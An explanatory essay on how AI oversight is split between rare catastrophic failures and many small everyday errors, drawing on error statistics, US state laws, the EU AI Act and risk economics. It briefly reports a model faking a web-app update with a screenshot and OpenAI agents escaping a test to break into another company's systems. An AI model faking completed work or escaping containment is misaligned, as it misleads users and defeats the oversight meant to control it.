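# Dividing oversight between rare AI catastrophes and accumulating small AI errors

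## Two kinds of AI failure and how oversight is now divided between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in one large event, such as an attack on a power grid, or through many small mistakes that nobody notices individually. Companies, regulators and government safety institutes have to watch for both with the same limited staff, money and attention. *Oversight* means the testing, monitoring, inspection, incident reporting and enforcement that they apply to AI systems. Staff who are testing whether a model can help someone design a pathogen can't use that time to check how often it misreads a benefits form, so these organizations have to divide staff time between the two, either openly or by default.

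An *acute catastrophe* is a rare failure that causes very large harm in one identifiable event. Statutes in California and New York include examples, such as a model giving expert-level help in releasing a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people.

*Diffuse errors* are frequent small failures spread over many people, each too minor or too hard to trace to draw a response. Arnold and Llerena (2026) mention a real example in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, asked a model to update a web app, and the model produced a screenshot of a fake version instead of doing the work. METR noticed because it was looking for such failures. A shop owner who had paid for the update might lose an afternoon over it and would probably not report it. Added up across everyone who uses such a tool, the loss may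 be large.

These are the ends of a range, and many failures fall between them. Suppose a faulty update makes a hiring tool reject 40,000 qualified applicants over one weekend. The failure has a date and a single cause, as a catastrophe does, but each applicant loses one chance at one job and probably never learns why. Failures vary in how much harm the largest single event does and in how easily anyone can trace the harm to its cause. These two properties usually increase together, but they don't have to.

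### How small errors build up

Small errors can become large harm in three ways, and a safeguard against one of them may do nothing about the others.

The simplest way small errors accumulate is by adding up across people, even if the errors never interact. If an AI system gives N answers in a year, a fraction p of them are harmful, and each harmful answer does h harm on average, then the *aggregate harm* (the total harm of many separate failures over a population and a period) is N × p × h. Halving any one of the three numbers halves the total, so a company can reduce the harm by making the system err less often, making its errors easier to correct, or keeping it away from uses where errors do the most harm.

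Errors can also compound along a chain of steps. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, with each step building on the one before. If each step has a probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, then all n steps go right with probability (1−p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is 1−(1−p)^n. At 1% per step, that chance passes 50% at the 69th step and reaches 63% by the 100th.

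| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The formula can overstate the risk, because it counts every error, including the many that do no damage, and assumes that nobody corrects any along the way. If a checker catches nine in ten mistakes at each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of an error somewhere in the chain falls from 63% to about 10%. The formula is still useful for setting quality targets, because an error rate that sounds excellent for a single answer may be quite inadequate for a long task. To keep a 100-step task below a 5% chance of error, each step has to go wrong less than about once in 1,950 tries.

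*Correlated errors* are errors that many systems or users suffer together because they rely on the same model or data. Suppose 1,000 clinics each have an AI tool with a 1% chance of a serious fault on any given day (invented figures). If the tools fail independently, about ten clinics have a fault on a typical day, and seldom fewer than four or more than sixteen. If every clinic uses the same model and its fault appears everywhere at once, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 clinics fail on the remaining day. The long-run average is ten clinics a day in both cases.

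Correlation between the clinics' faults changes the spread around the average. The variance of the number of failing clinics is Np(1−p)[1+(N−1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two clinics' faults. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and roughly how far the number is from the average on an ordinary day, is about 3 clinics when ρ is zero and about 100 when ρ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice by comparing two clinics, raises it to about 10. So a population of small, separate errors can turn into something close to an acute catastrophe without any rise in the error rate, because more organisations have bought the same product.

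### Expected harm, and two equal sums

People usually start comparing a rare disaster with a stream of small losses by calculating the *expected harm* of each, which is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by the size of its harm, added up over all outcomes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists expected harm as one of four meanings of "risk", along with an unwanted event, its cause, and its probability. Its example is a language model that gives wrong medical advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation.

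That illustration gives $5,000 only if every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. If one wrong answer in a thousand does, the figure is $5. Such calculations are easy to get wrong, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the probability.

A larger example, again with invented numbers, compares the two kinds of failure. Suppose people act on 12 billion answers from AI systems each year. One in a thousand of those answers is harmful, and each harmful answer costs the person $50. That makes 12 million harmful answers and $600 million in harm a year. Suppose the same systems also have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $600 billion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $600 billion divided by 1,000, which is also $600 million a year.

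On this measure the two deserve equal concern, but their costs are spread very differently over time. If the small errors are independent, their number varies from year to year by only about 3,500 in 12 million, so they cost close to $600 million every year. The disaster costs nothing in 999 years out of 1,000. The chance that it happens at least once is about 1% over a decade and 5% over fifty years. An agency that answers for its results every year will therefore nearly always have to explain the small errors and almost never the disaster, whichever costs more on average.

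The losses also differ in whether people can recover from them. Most people can absorb a $50 loss, although some of the 12 million losses may fall repeatedly on the same people. A $600 billion loss in one event could bankrupt insurers and cause further losses that the original estimate left out. If the harm includes deaths, the dollar figure depends on a decision about how to value a death.

The 0.1% error rate is also easier to check than the 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a catastrophe. Reviewers could draw 100,000 answers at random and should find about 100 harmful ones, give or take twenty, as long as they can recognise harm when they see it. Nobody can check the chance of a catastrophe that way. The probability of ten years without one is 99% if the true annual chance is 1 in 1,000 and 90% if it is 1 in 100, so a quiet decade barely distinguishes the two. But the expected harm is $600 million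 in the first case and $6 billion in the second. The apparent equality between the two kinds of failure therefore depends on an estimate that would take far too long to check against experience.

The most practical limitation of expected harm is that it measures the size of a problem but not how much of it another dollar would remove. Suppose small errors and a rare disaster each account for $600 million in expected harm a year. A $10 million team could either cut the rate of small errors by a tenth, saving $60 million a year, or halve the chance of the disaster, saving an expected $300 million a year. The team should work on the disaster. If it could instead halve the error rate or cut the chance of the disaster by a tenth, it should work on the errors. Equal expected harms therefore don't in themselves justify equal budgets.

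### What the state laws cover

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models, which it defines as those trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes its purpose as generating evidence about AI risk for later policy. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose them, and public bodies check. The definition of risk matters a great deal in a law with this purpose, because it determines what kind of evidence anyone will collect.

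The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

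The 12 million losses of $50 meet none of this test's criteria. They total $600 million, which is below the threshold for property loss. Even if the error rate rose tenfold and the losses reached $6 billion a year, they would not qualify, because no single incident would account for the total. A wrong answer about a tax form also isn't a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control. The hiring tool's weekend of errors does look like a single incident, but it fails the test too because it causes no deaths or property loss.

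An earlier draft came slightly closer to covering accumulated harm. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a version that set a higher casualty threshold, 100 people, but defined an event more loosely, as "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A long run of similar harms might have qualified as a course of conduct, although the draft still required a dangerous capability behind it. The final law halved the threshold and dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct", so it covers smaller disasters than the draft did but fewer slow ones.

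SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Two of these have a lower threshold than catastrophe, since one injured person is enough if the injury results from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The third is harm on the catastrophic scale. The fourth kind requires no injury or damage. It covers a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

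Besides missing small harms, the law can miss warnings of large ones. After OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test in mid-2026 and broke into another company's systems, a state official told a hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a September 2026 executive order that asked state agencies for recommendations, due on 16 November, on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Most of these measures are meant to catch the next escape earlier. Wider incident reporting could in principle cover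 frequent small harms too, depending on how it is drafted.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed since it was first signed, so older summaries of it are now misleading. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's note on the December 2025 version, gives the threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (law-firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The current statute uses California's figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, and also requires a single incident (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two definitions match. As of December 2026,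 the act is not yet in force; it takes effect on 1 January 2027, under a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists all three states as having legislated on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Arnold and Llerena read the three laws as defining a critical safety incident identically. On that reading, California's "single incident" wording is now also in the other two states' laws.

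### The federal gap

Congress is considering bills on frontier AI but has enacted none. In September 2026, Mission Local wrote that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Existing national measures are weaker. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump, and that a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers looked likely to escalate. Both respond to the cybersecurity practices of a few large developers. For now, the state definitions are the most exact in American law specific to frontier AI.

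General law also applies to decisions made with AI. A lender that unlawfully turns people down is responsible whether a clerk or a model made the decision. But that kind of enforcement usually begins with someone who knows they were wronged, and people wronged by diffuse errors, by definition, mostly don't know it.

### Two tracks in the European Union

The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). It treats a tool that screens job applicants as a high-risk use even if the model inside it is modest, and a very capable general-purpose model as one with "systemic risk" regardless of what customers do with it.

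On the high-risk track, the harm that triggers a report is far smaller than in California, and one victim is enough. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The rights clause matters most for everyday errors, since a biased hiring tool doesn't injure anyone's health but may well break discrimination law. The European Commission's draft guidance on the reporting duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), also covers "widespread infringements", which are breaches of the law that affect people across several member states. Of all the reporting triggers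 in these laws, this one comes closest to recognising harm by how widely it spreads.

Even so, reporting is usually based on individual serious incidents. A $50 loss is not serious harm to property, so none of the 12 million such losses in a year would qualify on its own. The provider would have something to report only if it found a pattern among them that violated a protected right, or that broke the law widely enough.

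The other track puts a separate duty on providers of systemic-risk models. They must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the OpenAI break-in, which did not have to be reported in California, was reportable in Europe, and note that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. They also warn that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

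Oversight of the two kinds of failure is moving at different speeds. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the main obligations on high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Europe has the rules best suited to frequent individual harm, but the core of them won't apply for at least another year, while its reporting duty for the most capable models is already in use.

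### What companies commit themselves to

Developers also set their own thresholds. After an international summit on AI in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published *frontier safety frameworks*, documents that explain how they plan to identify and control catastrophic risks. State laws have since given these documents legal weight. New York's statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the single-incident test applies to the companies' own frameworks too. A company may include other harms, but the definition doesn't require it.

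The companies' frameworks are about large disasters, yet they are mostly imprecise about severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which means stating the maximum risk it will accept in terms of probability and severity. The thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. A regulator can check whether a numerical threshold has been met, but it can't enforce a threshold of "severe" harm without first settling what the word means.

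The scores measure what companies wrote down, and their actual practice may be better or worse. It matters more for the division of oversight that the frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking, and that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has yet identified. A fixed list of disasters will tend to leave out harm from a slow build-up of small errors.

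As of late 2026, the rules written for the most capable models mostly address single large events, and they have gaps even there. Europe's rules for high-risk uses cover incidents that injure just one person, but their main obligations won't take effect for at least another year. None of these reporting duties is triggered by a yearly total of small losses.

People disagree about whether that order of priority is right. Some put rare catastrophes first because a single one could outweigh all the small errors together and might be impossible to undo. Others put accumulated everyday harm first because it affects people now, in amounts they can rarely trace or report, and because ordinary testing and correction can reduce it. Kasirzadeh defends a third view, that small disruptions can themselves weaken a society until a modest shock causes a catastrophe, so neglecting small errors leaves one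 cause of catastrophe unaddressed.

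## The case for putting rare catastrophes first

Most people who would put rare catastrophes first accept that small AI errors do real harm. They argue that society can notice and correct small errors, but can't learn from a disaster it doesn't recover from. Much of this thinking comes from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who write about *existential risks*, meaning risks that could permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential.

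### Losses that nobody can undo

If a benefits office finds that its AI tool has been misreading a form, it can fix the tool, recheck old cases and pay people what it owes them. Nobody could make such corrections after an existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argues that existential risks allow no second chances and so require foresight rather than trial and error. Even survivable disasters teach people only for a while. Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that humanity mostly learns through trial and error, which works only while people still feel the pain.

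Irreversibility also makes approving a dangerous model a worse mistake for a regulator than delaying a harmless one. If the regulator delays a model that turns out to be harmless, the public gets its benefits some months late. If it approves a dangerous model and the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law article on large-scale AI risks, Kolt (2024) argues more generally that acting early keeps open the option of regulating differently later, and that compensation can't make up for some losses.

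Economists use the same reasoning to decide whether to wait for better evidence. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, contrasts carbon dioxide with pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which clear from the air quickly. If carbon dioxide peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, the level would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years. "Wait and see" can therefore be a sensible policy for sulphur dioxide but is risky for carbon dioxide.

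Irreversibility is a strong reason to put society-wide disasters first, but it doesn't apply to everything the law calls catastrophic. Ord excludes even a new dark age, because humanity might recover from it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread harm, such as several million deaths. The California and New York laws set the threshold at just over fifty deaths or serious injuries. A society can recover from an accident on that scale. The victims' families may not, but a single death caused by a chatbot's medical advice is just as permanent.

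Developers and regulators can also learn from failures that are not catastrophic. For example, the escape of OpenAI's agents exposed a weakness in containment before anything far worse happened. Trial and error works for near misses like this one if somebody reports them, so Ord's argument also supports wider incident reporting.

### Harm missing from the record

When harms have a *heavy tail*, rare and extreme events account for much of the total expected harm. A short record will probably contain none of these events, so it is a poor guide to future harm. Past incidents would be a good guide if the worst were only somewhat worse than the typical one.

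A record of past AI incidents can miss much of the expected harm. Suppose about 100 incidents a year each cause between $1 million and $1 trillion in damage, and incidents above any given size become ten times rarer each time that size rises tenfold. Each tenfold band, such as $1 million to $10 million, then contributes the same expected harm, because the greater damage in higher bands exactly offsets the lower frequency. The range contains six such bands, so the top two, which cover incidents above $10 billion, hold a third of the expected harm. But an incident that large happens only about once a century, so a ten-year record has about one chance in ten of including one. A regulator who set budgets from that record would probably leave out a third of the expected harm.

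How quickly the tail thins out therefore matters a great deal, and we can learn little about it from ordinary data. Weitzman illustrated this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted two standard curves to the same two assumptions, a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. One was a normal curve, whose tail thins out very fast, and the other was a Pareto curve, whose tail thins out slowly (a "fat tail" in Weitzman's terms).

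| Warming of at least | Chance on the normal curve | Chance on the Pareto curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 2% | 6% |
| 10°C | 7 in 10 million | 1.4% |
| 12°C | 3 in 10 billion | 0.8% |

The two curves give the same probability at 4.5°C, but at 10°C their probabilities differ by a factor of 20,000. Weitzman admitted that fitting such curves was mostly conjecture, and used them to show how much the result depends on a seemingly casual choice of curve. Someone who thinks the two curves equally likely should put the chance of 10°C at 0.7%, which is about half the heavy-tailed figure and 10,000 times the other.

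Scarce evidence is also a reason to expect heavy tails. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts with a quantity that follows a normal curve of unknown spread. An analyst has to estimate the spread from limited observations and then average over all the values that fit them. Some of those values are large and add probability at the extremes, so the resulting curve looks almost normal in the middle but has a heavy tail. More observations thin the tail, but no finite number removes it. Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption about how badly people want to avoid ruin, and found that the amount society should give up to avoid the worst outcomes grows without limit unless the analyst caps how bad they can be. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

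Weitzman notes that the problem disappears when a risk can affect only one small part of what a person or society has. An AI error that costs its user $50 has a built-in limit, but nobody knows the limit for a model that helps someone release a pathogen. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible global disasters but worried more about the climate. He found asteroids less worrying because astronomers know roughly how often large ones hit, and he found engineered crops less worrying because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. Researchers have no comparable reassurance about advanced AI.

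The economist William Nordhaus accepted that extreme events can matter but thought the dismal theorem holds only under narrow conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of a building code that sets a minimum distance from an earthquake fault. As planners consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the best distance usually changes little, whereas under the theorem it would grow without limit. Nordhaus also looked at historical collapses in consumption and found that the tails of their distribution were not heavy enough to trigger the theorem. *Testing the dismal theorem* applied a statistical test to three widely used climate-economy models. It found no support for the theorem in two of them, and found support in the third only when analysts discounted future harm at a low rate.

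The case for putting catastrophes first doesn't depend on an infinite loss, so this criticism doesn't refute it. Rare events only have to account for a large share of the expected harm, as in the trillion-dollar example. Whether AI harms follow that pattern is still an open question, and it can't be answered with climate models.

### Averaging over an uncertain probability

People often treat disagreement about a probability as a reason to wait, but it can be a reason to act. Suppose three estimates of the annual chance of a catastrophe are equally credible: 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Anyone calculating expected harm should use their average:

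(0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.01) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0034, or about 1 in 300

The highest estimate accounts for 99% of that average, and replacing the lowest with zero would hardly change it. The average is also more than thirty times the middle estimate, which many people would pick as a compromise.

For the $600 billion disaster in the earlier example, the pessimistic estimate of a 1 in 300 chance per year means about $2 billion in expected annual harm, more than three times the $600 million from small errors. The middle estimate gives only $60 million. If the other two estimates split the remaining weight equally, the disaster has the higher expected harm once the pessimistic estimate has more than about a 29% chance of being right.

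Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the average only slightly, from 1 in 297 to about 1 in 317, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Even a century without one would lower it only to about 1 in 630.

This method's weakness is that one very high estimate can dominate the average. Someone could raise the average just by persuading others to take such an estimate seriously, so analysts have to examine the reasons for the highest estimate most carefully.

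Very low estimates need checking too. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a calculation puts a risk at 1 in a billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. The paper's test case was the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. High estimates can also contain mistakes, but the effect is smaller. If a 1-in-100 estimate has an even chance of being worthless, the risk is still at least 1 in 200.

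### Who pays for a catastrophe

Some small errors get corrected without special AI oversight. Customers complain, switch products or sue, and regulators in fields such as banking and medicine can use the powers they already have. Kolt describes how Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers from ChatGPT because too many were wrong.

These pressures weaken when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion would be responsible for the $600 billion disaster in the earlier example, with its original expected harm of $600 million a year. The company can lose at most a sixth of the $600 billion, so its expected loss is at most $100 million a year. An owner who cared only about profit would spend no more than that to remove the risk. Kolt adds that competition also discourages caution, because a company that slows down for safety may lose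 its lead.

This is the weakest part of the case, because Kolt's main example of market failure is a diffuse harm. AI coding tools can introduce security flaws into software, and most of the resulting losses fall on the software's users. They can't easily trace a loss to the tool's maker, and each loses too little to organise a lawsuit.

Kolt also argued that regulators were neglecting large-scale AI risks. That criticism was about earlier proposals, including drafts of the EU's AI Act, and the newer state laws and Europe's systemic-risk rules have made much of it out of date. Kolt's advice on how to prepare is still useful. Kolt recommends that regulators look for large-scale harms in advance, combine safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, choose methods that still work as AI use grows, and keep trying new approaches. Kolt also recommends giving extra weight to the worst outcomes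 when comparing costs and benefits, as some industrial safety rules do for accidents with many deaths.

Kolt supports this extra weight with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's discussion of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Kolt reports that Sunstein considers it a poor rule for most public policy but a useful one when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Kolt rejects the stricter idea of putting safety above everything else, because giving up a useful technology also has downsides. Maximin is harder to defend once people can narrow the probability to a range, even a very wide one, because they can then average over that range.

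### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

If a large enough loss can outweigh any improbability, the argument seems to justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an example in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow. However little you believe the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has a positive expected value. Nordhaus similarly objects that Weitzman's assumptions imply society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^20.

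One reply is to treat the worst outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. A 1-in-10-billion chance of losing $1,000 trillion is an expected loss of $100,000, and no agency would reorganise itself over that. This reply helps less for people who count future generations. If extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives, the same chance amounts to an expected loss of a million lives. Anyone who accepts stakes of that size needs another reason to ignore far-fetched scenarios.

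The other reply is that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that a large enough possible harm deserves attention even at a low probability, dismisses the mugging objection on this ground. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely. This reply works only if such estimates are somewhat trustworthy.

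### Estimates without frequency data

Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) praises Ord's work on natural risks but says that anyone who announces a one-in-six chance of the world ending soon "has not a clue". The objection to the precision is fair, because nobody can count past AI catastrophes the way geologists count past eruptions. But an estimate of 1 in a million may be just as hard to justify, so the objection doesn't show that the risk is low.

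*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large set of trials to draw on either. Officials often have to use rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

Breaking the question into parts can make that judgement easier to inspect. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Disaster requires all four to fail. If the failures are independent, the risk is about 6% when each has a 50% chance of happening and 1 in 10,000 when each has a 10% chance.

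The method makes disagreements easier to locate, but it can't make up for missing data. Moving from 50% to 90% confidence in each safeguard cuts the estimated risk by a factor of more than 600, and if the safeguards tend to fail together, multiplying their failure probabilities understates the risk. The estimate also covers a few thousand years and includes near-extinction and loss of human autonomy, so it shouldn't be used directly in an annual budget.

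People who put catastrophes first can also point to events in 2026. Scientific barriers become harder to rely on as AI systems become more capable, and if those barriers were certain to fail, the 6% figure above would rise to 12.5%. The OpenAI escape also involved two kinds of behaviour listed in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so these steps towards a disaster are no longer hypothetical.

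It is less clear how far this should change the probability, because an escape is still a long way from mass deaths. Suppose such an escape is ten times as likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 as it is under either of the lower estimates. Observing one would then raise the average of the three estimates from about 1 in 300 to 1 in 120. The factor of ten is a guess, and a smaller one would raise the average less.

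### Showing that oversight works

An agency that prevents a rare disaster has trouble proving it, because a decade without one is likely whether or not the agency's work helps. An excellent agency and a useless one would probably have the same record, and both could claim credit for it.

Testing the inspectors directly is more informative. Kolt suggests planting flaws in high-risk AI systems and seeing whether outsiders offered rewards for finding flaws detect them. A regulator could do the same with its own staff. If they found 60 of 100 planted flaws one year and 80 of a similar set the next, it would have evidence of improvement long before any catastrophe. The test would still leave out dangers nobody had thought to plant.

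A safeguard also has to reduce the risk it is meant for. Nordhaus points out that if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, those impacts shouldn't affect the choice between policies. An agency that wants to move staff from everyday errors to AI catastrophes therefore needs to identify something those staff can change, such as how hard it is to steal a model's weights.

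## The case for putting accumulated everyday harm first

People who would put everyday errors first point out that this harm is already happening. Staff who work on these errors can usually name something they would change. They might correct a form that a model keeps misreading, or stop a hiring tool from screening out people with gaps in their work history, and then count the errors again a month later. Supporters can also draw on a finding from public health that the people at highest risk of a disease often account for a minority of cases.

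### Rose's prevention paradox

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared two ways of preventing disease. Doctors can find the people at highest risk and treat them, or a government can slightly lower everyone's risk, for example by requiring seat belts. The second way often prevents more cases. In the figures Rose used for Down's syndrome, women under 30 had the lowest risk, at 0.7 per 1,000 births, but because they had 78% of all babies, they had 51% of the babies with the condition. Women of 40 and over had a far higher risk but only 13% of the cases.

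A measure that does a lot for a population may do very little for any one person in it, which Rose called the prevention paradox.

A small AI risk spread across many people can cause more total harm than a large risk to a few. In an invented example, 50 million people ask a chatbot about their health, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of serious harm from a wrong answer. An AI tool calculates drug doses for another 100,000 people in hospital, and each has a 1-in-100 chance a year of serious harm from a wrong dose. The chatbot harms 5,000 people a year and the dosing tool harms 1,000, although a patient's risk is a hundred times a chatbot user's. Making the dosing tool perfect would prevent 1,000 cases a year. Cutting the chatbot's harmful answers by a quarter would prevent 1,250, although it would lower each user's risk by only 1 in 40,000, too little for anyone to notice.

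This is a good argument against looking only where the risk per person is highest, which is roughly how Europe's AI Act chooses its high-risk systems. It's a weaker argument against working on catastrophes, because Rose compared people with different risks of the same disease. The dosing tool can also cause more total harm. If a million patients relied on it, it would harm 10,000 of them and should come first.

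Even people who know Rose's work find it hard to apply. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls an epidemiologist who had just lectured on Rose and then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway. The epidemiologist asked why anyone would bother with his friend rather than with boy racers. John thinks this reaction is not simply irrational, because we have reason both to protect the people in most danger and to do the most good overall, and sometimes we can't do both.

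### Harm that escapes legal notice

Rose's patients appear in hospital statistics, but Lu (2024) argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* that harm from AI often leaves no such record. Lu, a legal scholar, attributes this to three features: AI systems are everywhere, their effects on privacy or personal choice seldom cause an obvious injury or expense, and the effects build up with repetition. The data one app collects may reveal little about someone, but a company that combines a hundred such collections can piece together much of that person's life. Companies' secrecy about their systems makes the harm harder to detect, and weak accountability makes it harder to correct.

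Lu points to gaps in the law. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative systems only if they are reasonably likely to cause "significant harm", so a design that nudges people slightly, many times a day, may be legal. American courts have been reluctant to recognise privacy harms that are intangible and may only hurt someone later. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission can treat minor harm to many consumers as a substantial injury when it decides whether a business practice is unfair. But the commission has to discover the practice first, and Lu expects it to pursue only the few cases that attract public attention.

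Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) makes a similar criticism of EU law. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) describes effects that come from many individually lawful design choices and that regulators can't easily attribute to one company. The agency concedes that evidence of any effect on trade is still limited.

Lu's examples vary in strength. Researchers have documented a health-scoring system that rated Black patients as lower-risk than they were, which kept some from getting care. Lu's suggestion that algorithms contributed to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol is much harder to establish. The article supports the claim that law neglects accumulated harm, but it doesn't compare that harm with catastrophes because Lu sets existential risk aside at the start.

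Adding up individual losses can miss harm to society as a whole. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) illustrates this with a biased facial recognition system. A person the system wrongly singles out suffers an *individual harm*. The people of colour it treats this way suffer a *collective harm*, which is the sum of their individual harms. The system also causes a *societal harm*, because everyone, including people it never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally. The earlier formula, N × p × h, covers individual and collective harm but not societal harm.

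*Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2023) separates cases where "scale is more" from cases where "scale is different". Suppose a qualified applicant applies to 20 employers, and each employer's AI tool wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the tools make their mistakes independently, the applicant can expect about two wrongful rejections and fair consideration from the other 18 employers. If all 20 employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes, one good applicant in ten is wrongly rejected by every employer and the other nine by none. The number of wrongful rejections is the same on average, but in the second case some people are shut out of a career.

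### Low-risk systems as contaminants

Regulators usually assess AI systems one at a time, although most people use several every day. In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) compares systems legally classed as low-risk to contaminants such as lead, which harmed children at levels officials once accepted. He argues that a recommendation feed, a writing assistant and a companion chatbot might each pass a review and still harm people in combination.

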